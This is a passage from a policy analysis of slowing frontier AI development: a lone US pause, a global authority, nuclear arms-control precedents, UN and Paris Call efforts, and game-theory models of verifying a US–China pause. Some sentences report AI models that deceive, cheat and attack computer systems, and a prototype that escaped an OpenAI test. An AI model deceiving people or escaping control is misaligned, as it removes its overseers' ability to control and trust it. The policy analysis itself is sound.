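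Gan's inputs are illustrative, so none of these percentages is a forecast. The model also fixes China's behavior in advance, so China can't respond to an American pause by slowing down too or by speeding up to exploit it. The comparison between rules is more informative than any single percentage, but the ranking of the rules might also change with different inputs.

### The case for slowing down alone

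Supporters of a slowdown mainly want time for safety research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behavior. Current models can deceive, cheat and attack computer systems, so researchers can study these problems directly. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. The American lead could provide one year at most, which helps explain why his plan also includes coordination with China.

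A country could use a slowdown to improve its AI companies' security. The AI Futures Project says American companies are far from being able to protect their models against a foreign government. If they raced to superhuman AI, China might steal it almost immediately, and the United States would have taken the risks of racing without gaining a useful lead. A country that slowed down and put its effort into security might end up further ahead when the most dangerous systems arrived.

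China might also slow down in response. Its leaders have their own reasons to fear losing control of AI, and an American slowdown would make it easier for them to justify a matching policy. Even if China did not respond at first, American officials would learn how to audit companies and could use that experience in a later agreement.

The United States could also speed up again if China were about to overtake it. Its companies would restart with more compute than they had when they stopped, which would help them pull ahead. But the government would need to notice in time, and a rival might keep its best model secret. If Congress set the limit by statute, it could let the president suspend the limit without waiting for another vote.

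### The case against slowing down alone

The strongest objection is that a lead is easy to lose and may be impossible to recover. If advanced AI gives its owner a decisive military advantage, a president who misjudges the lead by a few months could leave the country unable to defend itself against a hostile power. The estimates above disagree by several months, so that mistake is quite possible. The slowdown would also give researchers at most a year, and they may not solve alignment in that time.

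Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a version of this argument when he said the United States could not pause because China would not, though he was open to talks. About a week later, Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Washington was willing to discuss "shared risks" with Beijing. By November, Bessent had agreed on a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents and expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

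In his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei called the idea of stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argued that the recipe for powerful AI was simple, and that if every company in the democracies held back, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going". He saw no way to persuade them to stop developing something so valuable, or to enforce a promise to stop. Semafor summarized his advice as moving fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe.

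By September, Amodei had changed his mind about slowing down, citing the faster progress since the summer and OpenAI's loss of control in July. But in November he still called a pause "infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), and insisted that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Anthropic likewise argues that democracies must lead in AI and should avoid making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up.

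In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei suggested a compromise in which the United States could use export controls to build a lead of perhaps two years and devote six months of it to safety. He admitted the plan might be futile. If the lead were only four to eight months, the same share, a quarter, would be one or two months.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but doubts that a Chinese lead would be as disastrous as Amodei suggests. Bauschard asks which capabilities the lead would cover, how large it would be and how long it would last. A slightly better model does not automatically produce military domination, which also depends on manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics. If AI became powerful enough to outweigh these, the United States might not be able to control it either.

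Gan's model partly supports that reply. In the model, if the leader stopped for three years while the follower kept going, the follower would overtake it. But the leader would reach the top of the scale first, less than four months after restarting, because the follower would have nobody left to copy and would do research much more slowly. This result is no longer reassuring if China could do something decisive while temporarily ahead, or if its own research is stronger than Gan assumes.

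### When to use the lead

A country that slows down alone gives up some of its lead, so it has to choose between slowing down now and saving that lead for when AI systems are more dangerous. The AI Futures Project is confident that the United States should slow sharply once AI can fully automate coding. Some of its members think doing so today would clearly help, while others expect the effect to be neutral or slightly positive.

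Waiting to slow down has an advantage if slowing early would use up a country's lead before the most dangerous period. More capable AI could also do some of the safety research. Marsh's *Early US policy priorities for AGI* describes a plan called "burn the lead", in which the United States would gain a lead of at least a year, build the most capable AI it could still control, and then use that lead to have the AI work on alignment. Marsh considers this much worse than an agreement with China because it would involve sabotaging rival projects, might provoke China into escalating, and would give American leaders an excuse to keep powerful models to themselves.

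A government that planned to wait might also never act. Officials could change their minds, or argue for so long over whether AI had automated coding that even more dangerous systems arrived first. Axios reported in September that OpenAI believed it had already built an "automated research intern", which suggests there may be little time to prepare. An early slowdown would give regulators practice and might make a later one easier to accept. It would also shrink the lead over China by less than it first appears to if China would otherwise have stolen the models built in the meantime.

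Gan calculated the best time to start a pause that includes safety research, using a model that begins when AI can automate coding. If full-speed development from that point to the top of the model's scale would take 18 months, the leader should pause immediately. If it would take 36 months, the leader should wait almost 15 months. The best date therefore depends on how quickly AI will improve after it automates coding, which officials will not know in advance.

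The AI Futures Project's members agree on starting a moderate slowdown now, mainly to learn how to run a stricter one. They suggest a trial in which companies devote 5–20% of their compute to safety research and publish the results. The trial would use up little of the American lead, and officials could test their auditors before having to rely on them.

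## What a global authority could do, and why none exists

A US president who slows AI development alone has about a year before China catches up. An authority with power over every developer worldwide would not face that deadline. Imagining such an authority in some detail is useful because any problem it could not solve would also be a problem for an agreement between the United States and China.

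### What would become easier

No developer could overtake the others by ignoring a limit, so the authority could set its rules based on safety alone. For example, Gan's objection to a monthly risk ceiling would no longer apply, because China would also be slowing down at the dangerous stage.

Companies would also gain nothing by moving work abroad if the limit were global. When limits are national, a developer can rent chips or open a laboratory in a country with looser rules, and governments that want the investment have a reason to keep their rules loose.

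The delay could also last much longer. The AI Futures Project thinks international agreements could make it last years, and potentially decades. In an essay on restraining AI development, Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, says he thinks a large coalition of countries could be reasonably confident of preventing world-ending AI for at least a few years, but doubts that it could do so for decades.

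### Hidden chips and better algorithms

Carlsmith's main doubt is about algorithms. Suppose an authority halts frontier development everywhere, but a secret project keeps 10% as much compute as the leading developer had. Carlsmith uses a 2024 estimate that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given performance every eight months. The project would need a tenfold improvement to match the halted frontier, which would take about 27 months at that rate. With 1% of the leader's compute, it would need about four and a half years.

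The newer estimate of a sixfold improvement every year shortens those times to about 15 and 31 months. A halt would probably slow progress, since researchers would have fewer chips for experiments, but automated AI research could speed it up again. The project would also only have matched models the authority had already tolerated, and the greater danger would begin when it surpassed them.

The authority could lower its compute limits as algorithms improved, but inspectors would then have to watch ever smaller data centres. Policing research on algorithms would be even harder, because it doesn't require large buildings or power lines. Carlsmith says the surveillance needed to rule out illicit projects everywhere would become "extremely scary in itself".

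### Deciding what is safe enough

Even with power over every country, officials at a global authority would have to judge which systems are dangerous using the same imperfect tests and conflicting expert estimates that a national regulator has.

They would also need a way to let safe work resume. Carlsmith considers this harder internationally than at home, because assessors may need to study a developer's most valuable secrets to judge a new model. A national regulator can keep one company's secrets from another, but an international body with American and Chinese staff would struggle to convince either government that nothing would leak. Any leak could also help secret projects.

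Governments could avoid the problem by sharing all their research, but the leading country would then give up its advantage. They could instead halt development without any procedure for approving new models. Carlsmith considers the lack of a procedure a significant flaw, since the halt is meant to allow time for safety research, which may need new models. He suggests that AI systems might one day do the assessments without revealing secrets, but does not claim to have a solution.

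### The price of waiting

A worldwide delay would postpone the benefits of advanced AI for everyone. Carlsmith makes a rough estimate of this loss. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people, or 0.75%, die each year. He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, at about 0.1% a year. He assumes that safe superintelligence would eliminate both risks, which is generous to the case for moving quickly.

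On those figures, another year of delay benefits people alive today if it cuts the chance of an AI catastrophe by more than 0.75 percentage points, and benefits humanity's long-term survival if it cuts that chance by more than 0.1 points. If the first year of safety research reduces the risk from 20% to 15%, that 5-point cut is well above both thresholds. If the tenth year reduces it from 2% to 1.8%, the delay is still good for humanity's survival but bad for people alive today.

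In a 2026 analysis that Carlsmith discusses, the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers only people alive today, assumes they have a 2.5% risk of dying each year, and concludes that they would benefit from a delay of a few years at most. Carlsmith thinks 2.5% is too high and gives great weight to future generations, so he favors a delay of at least a few years and perhaps many more. But he warns against demanding near-proof of safety before development resumes, because the other risks continue during the delay.

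### Domestic and international pacing compared

The AI Futures Project would use broadly similar limits at home and internationally, but expects them to work differently:

| | One country acting alone | International agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Time gained | About a year | Years, potentially decades |
| Consent needed | One government, perhaps including its legislature | At least two rival governments, preferably more |
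| Verification | Auditors inside companies should be enough | Stronger checks, probably including special hardware |
| Openness | Companies publish their safety research | Companies might publish all AI research |
| Unused compute | Limited build-up | Large build-up that could drive very fast progress if the agreement collapsed |

Verification has to be stronger between countries because a government can do things a company would find difficult, such as tampering with equipment before it reaches a data centre.

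Full openness about AI research would make violations easier to spot. If only the United States published everything, it would give its algorithms to China. It might accept that loss in an agreement that also opened Chinese research, especially if China was likely to steal the algorithms anyway.

The main drawback of a long agreement is that compute would build up. If the stock of compute kept doubling every six months, as Gan assumes, it would be 1,024 times as large after five years. With the diminishing returns Gan assumes, research would restart at 32 times its old pace and could make a year's progress in about 11 days. Companies might well buy fewer chips during a long halt, and an authority could restrict production. The AI Futures Project's own plan includes "mutually assured compute destruction", which is meant to prevent the stock from being used in a race if the agreement fails.

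### Concentrated power

Carlsmith's biggest worry about restraint is that it could put too much power in too few hands. A national aviation regulator approves aircraft without building any, but an international AI regulator would be harder to keep separate from the developer, because there is no neutral third party that rival governments trust. Those governments might merge their frontier work into one project, or a single country might enforce the rules through military supremacy.

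A risk ceiling would add to the pressure to merge, because one project could meet it much more easily than several could. In the earlier example, the monthly allowance would rise from about 0.95% for each of three developers to 2.8% for a single one. But whoever controlled that single project would have no competitor and perhaps no government strong enough to stop them.

Carlsmith replies that unrestrained AI development could also concentrate power, in the company or government that wins the race. A slower pace would give countries more time to build checks and balances. They could divide oversight among several independent bodies and require those bodies to work in public. He still worries about plans that rely on AI-powered military dominance, even by a coalition of democracies.

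A global authority could also help authoritarian governments catch up with democracies, by giving them time or by exposing American research. In principle, it could hold every country at its current level and preserve the democracies' lead. Carlsmith doubts that real agreements would work that well, and thinks advocates of AI safety have been too reluctant to admit the trade-off.

### One mistake applied everywhere

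If a global authority relied on a faulty safety test, no country would have a stricter test to fall back on. But if countries regulate separately and one dangerous system can harm the whole world, a single regulator's failure could put every country at risk.

Suppose ten countries each have a 5% chance of wrongly approving a catastrophic system. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one approves it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A single authority with the same error rate would have a 5% chance of approving it. But a single authority does worse with a harmless and useful system. If each regulator has a 5% chance of wrongly banning such a system, a single authority would have a 5% chance of denying it to everyone, whereas ten independent regulators would almost never all ban it.

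Real regulators copy one another's methods, so the difference would be smaller. The example still supports a narrow authority that judges only systems capable of worldwide harm and leaves everything else to national governments.

### Rules that outlast their reason

An authority might also keep restrictions after they stopped being useful. Its staff would depend on the rules for their jobs, and established developers might welcome protection from newcomers. Because the restrictions would apply everywhere, no country could show the others the benefits of developing AI without them.

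Carlsmith suggests expiry dates for rules and regular decisions about whether to move to the next level of capability. But an expiry date makes it easier for a government that wants to race to end a rule too early, because it only has to block the renewal. If a rule has no expiry date, a government can block its repeal. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions on Iraq in August 1990 with no end date, so any permanent member could veto their removal. Most lasted until May 2003, despite years of complaints about the harm to civilians.

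### The Baruch Plan of 1946

Governments would have to create a global AI authority by agreement, and those with the most to lose could refuse. Carlsmith thinks governments are capable of the necessary effort. He cites the Second World War, in which the Allies mobilised 60 to 80 million people and spent about $6 trillion in today's money. But the Allies all recognised their enemies, whereas governments today disagree about how dangerous AI is.

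The nearest precedent is the international authority that the American delegate Bernard Baruch proposed to the UN Atomic Energy Commission in June 1946. It would have owned or managed every activity that could lead to an atomic bomb, from uranium mines to enrichment plants, and licensed and inspected less dangerous work. The United States, the only country with atomic bombs, would have given up its stock of about nine once the controls were working. No government could have used its Security Council veto to avoid punishment for a violation.

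The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, wanted the opposite order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then work out the controls. The Soviet Union also refused to give up its veto.

Baruch's plan would have required the Soviets to admit inspectors and abandon their secret bomb project while the Americans still had bombs. Gromyko's would have required the Americans to destroy their bombs before they could check what the Soviets were building. In December the commission backed Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not work without the Soviets, and it went no further. The Soviets tested their first bomb in August 1949.

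The United States and China could easily repeat this argument. Washington might want inspectors in Chinese data centres before American companies stopped, while Beijing might want the stop first. The gap between them is much smaller than the gap between the United States and the Soviet Union in 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, so a simultaneous halt should be easier to arrange. But China would still have to accept second place for as long as the halt lasted. Copying Baruch's plan in full would also require governments to put some of the world's most valuable private companies under international control.

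### Copying the nuclear inspectorate

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, is far weaker than the authority Baruch proposed. It cannot decide which reactors a country may build. Its main policing job is to check that governments do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons.

Most of that work rests on the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970. Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and accept inspections of their nuclear material. Inspectors compare official records with what they find, and use cameras and seals to detect tampering. They aim to notice the loss of as little as 8 kilograms of plutonium, roughly enough for one bomb. If a government has accepted an extra agreement, the Additional Protocol, inspectors can also visit some places it has not declared as holding nuclear material.

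The International Atomic Energy Agency cannot force its way into a building or send in troops. Its 35-member board reports a country to the UN Security Council if it finds that the country has broken its obligations. In 1993 North Korea refused to let inspectors visit two suspected nuclear waste sites. It announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

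The system has still done better than many people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. That record helps explain the appeal of an AI version. In May 2023 OpenAI's leaders wrote that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for superintelligence, with the power to inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment.

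The NPT is a poor model for slowing the frontier, however, because it let the five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons keep them. Those five do not have to open their weapons programs to the IAEA. An AI treaty built the same way would require inspections in countries with no frontier developers and exempt the United States and China. It might later help stop dangerous systems from spreading, but a slowdown has to begin with the countries leading development.

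The inspection agency is a better model than the treaty because a permanent staff could keep an inventory of chips and develop common methods for checking it. But AI is harder to control than plutonium. A bomb needs kilograms of material that is hard to produce, while anyone who steals a model's weights can copy them like any other computer file. Inspectors can count chips, but the number needed for a given capability keeps falling.

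Time is another obstacle. The IAEA opened three and a half years after President Eisenhower proposed it in December 1953, and the NPT took effect more than 12 years after the IAEA opened. At the IAEA's pace, an AI agency proposed today would open in mid-2030, and by then AI may already have fully automated coding.

### What the Security Council could order

The Security Council already has some of the powers that a global AI authority would need. If it decides that something threatens international peace, the UN Charter lets it order sanctions or authorise force, and every UN member must comply with its binding decisions. The Council also used this power in 2004 to pass Resolution 1540, which required every country to adopt laws against the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons to terrorists and other non-state groups.

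A similar resolution could order governments to license large training runs or report their AI chips. Each government would still have to write and enforce its own law, so a country that wanted to protect its developers could do the job badly.

The Council would also have to pass the resolution, which takes at least nine of its 15 votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, France or Britain. *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026) reports that at a Council meeting on AI on 23 September, White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios said rapid progress at the frontier was no reason to pause. Russia's deputy ambassador wanted each country to decide on its own controls. France called for common rules within the UN, and Britain called for safety and transparency from AI companies.

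China called for shared global governance while the United States rejected international controls, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). It is hard to tell how much China would accept in practice, because a likely American veto lets Chinese diplomats support global governance without agreeing to any particular limit.

The experts and executives who addressed the Council did not ask it to take control of AI development. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist, wanted countries to agree on what counts as an AI incident and to report incidents through a shared system. Amodei proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). He also wanted ways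 for governments to assess frontier models and check one another's compliance. Such agreements would be much easier to reach than one to slow AI development generally, and could give inspectors their first experience of checking compliance.

### Guterres's call for a global framework

The UN has two newer bodies devoted to AI, both created by the General Assembly. One is a 40-member scientific panel, which the UN describes as an early-warning system. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in which governments discuss policy. Neither body can order a developer or a government to do anything.

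In September, UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned that voluntary pauses would not solve the problem if they were "isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, he urged countries to develop a framework within a year for managing AI risks and to back it with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

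allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that the framework would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency rules and independent evaluation of advanced models. Guterres said AI models must not advance faster than people's ability to control their safety. Taken literally, that would require a slowdown whenever safety work fell behind. But he also said he did not want to stop innovation, and he named no limit on development or penalty for exceeding one.

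The appeal issued at the summit is only for governments to "begin discussions". Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so someone else will have to hold them to the one-year target. Even if governments finish a framework, the United States would probably be free to stay out of it.

His plan would do more for countries that have had little say so far. Guterres noted that 111 of the countries at July's Global Dialogue had never before taken part in a discussion on AI. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, wanted foreign AI models to be sold only if buyers could cut them off in an emergency. This could help a small country protect its banks or hospitals from a malfunctioning model, but it would not stop the developer from building the next one.

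### The Paris Call

Two weeks before the Barbados summit, President Emmanuel Macron of France persuaded governments and companies to sign a declaration on AI safety known as the Paris Call. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments, including Britain, Canada and Japan, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Macron said that 18 heads of state or government and 11 AI leaders supported the declaration by 23 November.

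The promise most relevant to a slowdown is developers' commitment to mechanisms that can stop their models, including "during training and internal use". This goes further than rules about public releases, and might cover a prototype like the one that escaped from OpenAI's test in July. But the declaration does not specify when a company must use these mechanisms or who could order it to. It requires outside evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and national authorities remain responsible for oversight.

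Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the French safety group CeSIA thought the declaration was too weak. It contains no deadlines or common risk limits, and the United States, China, Google and Meta were not among the original signatories. Its sections on shared testing methods and incident reports could still be useful, because governments that used the same tests and definitions would find it easier to negotiate a limit later.

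Macron has suggested making market access conditional on accepting the declaration's principles. If large economies did that, Google and Meta would have a commercial reason to comply even without signing. But like the EU's existing rules, the condition would not cover models that companies keep for internal use.

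## When an agreement between rivals holds

No global authority exists to enforce a slowdown, so the United States and China would each have to choose to keep an agreement. Even if both governments preferred a joint slowdown to a race, they might still race, because each could gain by advancing while the other waited.

### Why governments race when both would rather not

The prisoner's dilemma that Axios saw among AI companies can also arise between governments. In one example, Gan scores the outcomes for two countries that can each race or pause. Survival is worth 1 to each country. Control of advanced AI is worth another 4, which the countries split equally if both pause or both race. A country that races alone gets all 4. Racing subtracts 0.8 from a country's score and pausing subtracts 0.2. The chance of a catastrophe that wipes out everything of value is 10% if both pause, 20% if one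 races and 40% if both race.

If both pause, each scores 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. The same arithmetic gives the other scores:

| | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US pauses** | US 2.5, China 2.5 | US 0.6, China 3.2 |
| **US races** | US 3.2, China 0.6 | US 1.0, China 1.0 |

If China pauses, the United States scores 3.2 by racing and 2.5 by pausing. If China races, the United States scores 1.0 by racing and 0.6 by pausing. Racing is better in both cases, and the same is true for China. So both race and score 1.0, although they would each score 2.5 if both paused. A promise to pause does not help, because each country would still score higher by breaking it.

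This changes if racing alone is more dangerous than Gan assumes. Suppose both governments believe that a lone racer runs the same 40% risk as two racers, because the danger comes from the technology and not from the rush. Racing alone then scores 2.2 instead of 3.2, which is worse than the 2.5 from a joint pause. Pausing alone also drops, from 0.6 to 0.4, but it was already the worst outcome. Each country now does best by matching the other, which game theorists call an assurance game or trust dilemma. With these numbers, a country should pause if it is more than two-thirds confident that the other will. The prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game once the lone racer's risk passes 34%.

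*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence is already a trust dilemma, because it risks war and the undermining of liberal democracy as well as loss of control. Its example is a country that sees a 10% chance of losing control of the technology. In Gan's example, 10% would be far too low to make a joint pause more attractive than racing alone, so the argument holds only if the other dangers are large. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) also arrives at a trust dilemma, by scoring a joint halt at 5 and racing alone at 3.

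Other beliefs produce different games again. Each row after the first changes Gan's example:

| What both governments believe | Both pause | Race alone | Both race | Pause alone | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gan's example | 2.5 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Racing alone carries a 40% risk | 2.5 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 0.4 | Assurance game |
| Survival is worth 5 instead of 1 | 6.1 | 6.4 | 3.4 | 3.8 | Chicken: each wants the other to back down, but would back down itself to avoid a joint race |
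| Racing adds no risk, and pausing costs 1.0 in lost benefits | 1.7 | 3.7 | 1.9 | −0.1 | Deadlock: both prefer a race to a joint pause |

A government that thinks the dangers of AI are a hoax is probably in the last row and has no reason to negotiate a slowdown. But a small risk might be enough to change that. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a simplified race that is a deadlock in any single round, but once the risk that players build up by cutting corners passes about 13%, they do better overall if both play safe.

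### What an agreement has to achieve

In a prisoner's dilemma, an agreement can hold if each country is likely enough to catch the other cheating in time to respond. Gan models this as a sequence of decisions, starting with whether to join. Refusing leads to a race, which gives each country a payoff of 1.0, while an agreement that both keep gives each 2.5. Each therefore gains 1.5 from cooperating, and neither will monitor the other if doing so would reduce its own payoff by more than that.

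The countries then choose how much monitoring to pay for. Gan measures monitoring by the expected number of findings per month if a country is cheating, and assumes each country pays 27 times that number. With 1.5 to spend, they can afford about 0.056 findings a month, or one every 18 months.

Next, either country may secretly advance. The other has a response window, the time it has to act before the advance becomes decisive. At the start of a pause the window is 12 months, the time the follower would need to catch a halted leader. A country that cheats and isn't caught within the window scores 3.2, but if the other catches it and restarts, both are back in the race and score 1.0. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of getting caught reaches about 32%, because its expected score (0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2) is then about 2.5, the same as for complying.

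Finally, the threat to respond has to be credible. If the United States caught China cheating, it would score 1.0 by restarting and 0.6 by continuing to wait, so it would restart. In the game of chicken, it would score 3.8 by waiting and 3.4 by restarting, so it would wait. China would know this, and no amount of monitoring would deter it from cheating. A greater fear of catastrophe can therefore make an agreement harder to enforce.

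Putting these steps together, an agreement can hold if the monitoring needed to deter a secret advance costs no more than either side gains from cooperating. If C is a country's score when both pause, T when it races alone and R when both race, the condition for each country is:

k × ln[(T − R) / (C − R)] / w ≤ C − R

Here k is the cost of one unit of monitoring and w is the response window in months. In the example, the logarithm is ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383, so the monitoring needed at the start of the pause costs 27 × 0.383 / 12 = 0.86, well below the gain of 1.5.

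Meeting the condition makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. If each country expects the other to cheat, both will still race.

The condition also sets a low standard for safety. It makes cheating unprofitable, but a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. A president might want a 90% chance of catching a violation within the 12 months, but that much monitoring would cost about 5.2, more than three times what either country gains from the agreement. The most monitoring that both countries would pay for gives a 49% chance of catching a violation in that time.

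### Why an agreement can run out of time

The response window shrinks during a pause even if both countries comply. With compute still doubling every six months, a secret project that starts later has more chips and catches up sooner. Both countries' declared models stay exactly where they were, but each has less time to respond:

| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Cost of the monitoring needed | Gain from cooperating | Can the agreement hold? |
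|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | 1.5 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | 1.5 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | 1.5 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | 1.5 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | 1.5 | No |

The cost equals the gain at month 18.9, when the window is 6.89 months. After that, enough monitoring to deter cheating would still be possible, but neither country would find it worthwhile.

The date moves a great deal when the inputs change:

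| Change to Gan's example | Last month the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| No change | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research and verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | At least 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never starts |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader would win 55% of the control in a race | 10.8 |
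| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never starts |
| The countries are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |

Matched safety research helps an agreement hold by making the pause safer. Gan's simulations suggest it would cut the risk during a three-year joint pause by about a third. Applying that cut to the example's 10% risk raises the value of cooperating from 2.5 to 2.6, which makes cheating less tempting and leaves more to spend on monitoring. A leader could also make restraint more attractive by sharing other discoveries with a follower that holds back, as *The IAEA Solution* proposes.

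A delay in restarting development could leave a country behind a rival that breaks the agreement. If the agreement relied on restrictions built into the chips, the country would have to disable them before it could respond. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) warns that a rival could secretly prepare a way around the restrictions, then build a lead while the other country was still working on one.

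### What this means for a five-year pause

The AI Futures Project's Plan A includes a five-year pause. None of the changes in the table clearly keeps an agreement in place that long. Gan solved the example for a 36-month pause, and the calculation stops at month 31.8 because after that the scheduled restart would come before a secret project could catch up. Extending the same equations to five years gives a response window of about 3.5 months at the three-year mark and two months at the four-year mark. If monitoring cost half of Gan's starting figure, the agreement would hold until shortly after its third anniversary. Monitoring would have to cost about a sixth of that figure for the agreement to hold until nearly the end.

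Negotiators could also agree to a verified freeze on the stock of chips. In the model, the time inspectors have to find a violation before it succeeds shrinks only because research capacity grows, and a freeze would stop it from shrinking. Without one, inspectors would have to find violations faster each year. A violation that began at month 12 would succeed in 8.6 months, so a rule that allowed a year to find it would be too slow.

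### The assumptions behind the dates

Gan made up the values of survival and control, and no evidence supports them. The outcome also depends on the levels of risk. In Gan's wider simulation, racing carries an 80% risk of catastrophe, so high that a threat to restart is not credible at first. Safety research makes the threat credible after 6.1 months, but the agreement can then hold only until month 10.4. In a milder scenario, where racing carries a 28% risk, the threat is credible immediately, but cooperation is less valuable and the agreement fails almost as soon as it starts.

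Another assumption is that a country loses something decisive as soon as its rival overtakes it. But in Gan's simulation, a leader overtaken during a three-year halt would still reach the top of the capability scale first. If only finishing first mattered, the follower would gain little by cheating, and an agreement would be much easier to keep.

The model also assumes that findings are always true and public, that a country can't stop cheating and hide the evidence, and that the leader's cheating would take 12 months to become decisive no matter when in the pause it began. If growing compute also sped up the leader's project, the agreement could fail at month 12.4. But governments that expected to renew an agreement many times would have more to lose by cheating.

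Finally, Gan's monitoring cost includes money and staff but not the risk that inspectors will learn secrets. That risk has historically been a major obstacle to arms control.

### Why arms control is rare

Countries spent about $2.7 trillion on their militaries in 2016, and rivals could often have kept the same balance of power for much less by agreeing to limits. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that fear of cheating does not fully explain why such agreements are rare, because a country can always prove that it is complying by letting inspectors go anywhere. But the inspectors may also learn where its weapons are, how they work and how to attack them. An agreement therefore needs enough openness to expose cheating without revealing so much that one side could exploit it.

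Between the world wars, the major naval powers agreed to limit large warships because spies and reporters could see them being built over several years. They made no such agreement on aircraft, since factories could switch from civilian planes to bombers. Inspections might have solved that problem, but British officials feared revealing how weak Britain's defenses were. In the 1990s, Iraq blocked inspectors from Saddam Hussein's palaces and from the security office that protected him. Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction by then, but inspections could have helped the United States overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

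Large AI data centres are easy to see, like the warships, but like the aircraft they have more than one use, since the same chips can serve customers or train a new model. Inspectors who looked closely enough to tell which the chips were doing might also see military work or learn valuable algorithms. If those secrets were worth 0.5 to each country on Gan's scale, only 1.0 of the gain would be left to offset the burden of monitoring, and the agreement would fail in just under six months instead of 18.9.

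### When information makes a race more dangerous

Even knowing how advanced a rival is can be dangerous. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) model two countries that can each give up some safety to improve their chance of winning the race. Both may sacrifice safety if they learn that they are close, but they compete less if they learn that they are far apart. In the model, public information is usually safer than secrecy, except when a small lead almost guarantees victory.

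In the extreme case where the stronger country always wins, the leader's level of safety equals the capability gap divided by "enmity", a number up to 1 that measures how much a country loses if its rival wins. On the model's scale, a country gives up one unit of capability to go from no safety to complete safety. With enmity at 0.9, a gap of 0.45 gives a safety level of 0.5 and a 50% chance of disaster. If the gap shrinks to 0.09, the chance of disaster rises to 90%.

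Secrecy can lead a country to race against a lead its rival does not have. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force came to believe that the Soviets were far ahead. The United States hurried to build its own long-range missiles. By 1961 it had 40 and learned that the Soviets had four, yet it had more than 1,000 by 1965. The launch of the Sputnik satellite in 1957 also spurred the United States, by publicly showing a real Soviet lead that it could close. The first American satellite followed within four months.

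The United States and China are only months apart in AI development, so detailed figures on each other's progress could speed up a race if the two governments believe a small lead would be decisive. Inspectors could reduce that danger by reporting whether a country has complied without revealing how capable its models are.

### What US–Soviet missile limits show

The United States and the Soviet Union limited some of their missiles, and what they could check largely determined what they agreed to. In 1964 the United States proposed freezing missile numbers, with inspections on each side's territory. The Soviets refused, and American officials privately doubted that the United States could accept the inspections either. By 1972, when the two countries signed the SALT I agreement, satellites could count missile launchers from space. According to Coe and Vaynman, this made a deal possible without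 inspectors, but it had to limit launchers because satellites could not reliably count the missiles themselves. An AI agreement might likewise start with data centres that outsiders can see, even though what happens inside them matters more.

Satellites alone could not verify compliance with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which covered smaller, mobile missiles. The United States first demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it did not want Soviet inspectors in its own sensitive factories. Negotiators settled on closer monitoring of a single factory on each side. At the Soviet plant, a sensor could identify any banned missile leaving the plant but did not reveal the details of permitted ones. Better technology made inspections acceptable by exposing fewer secrets.

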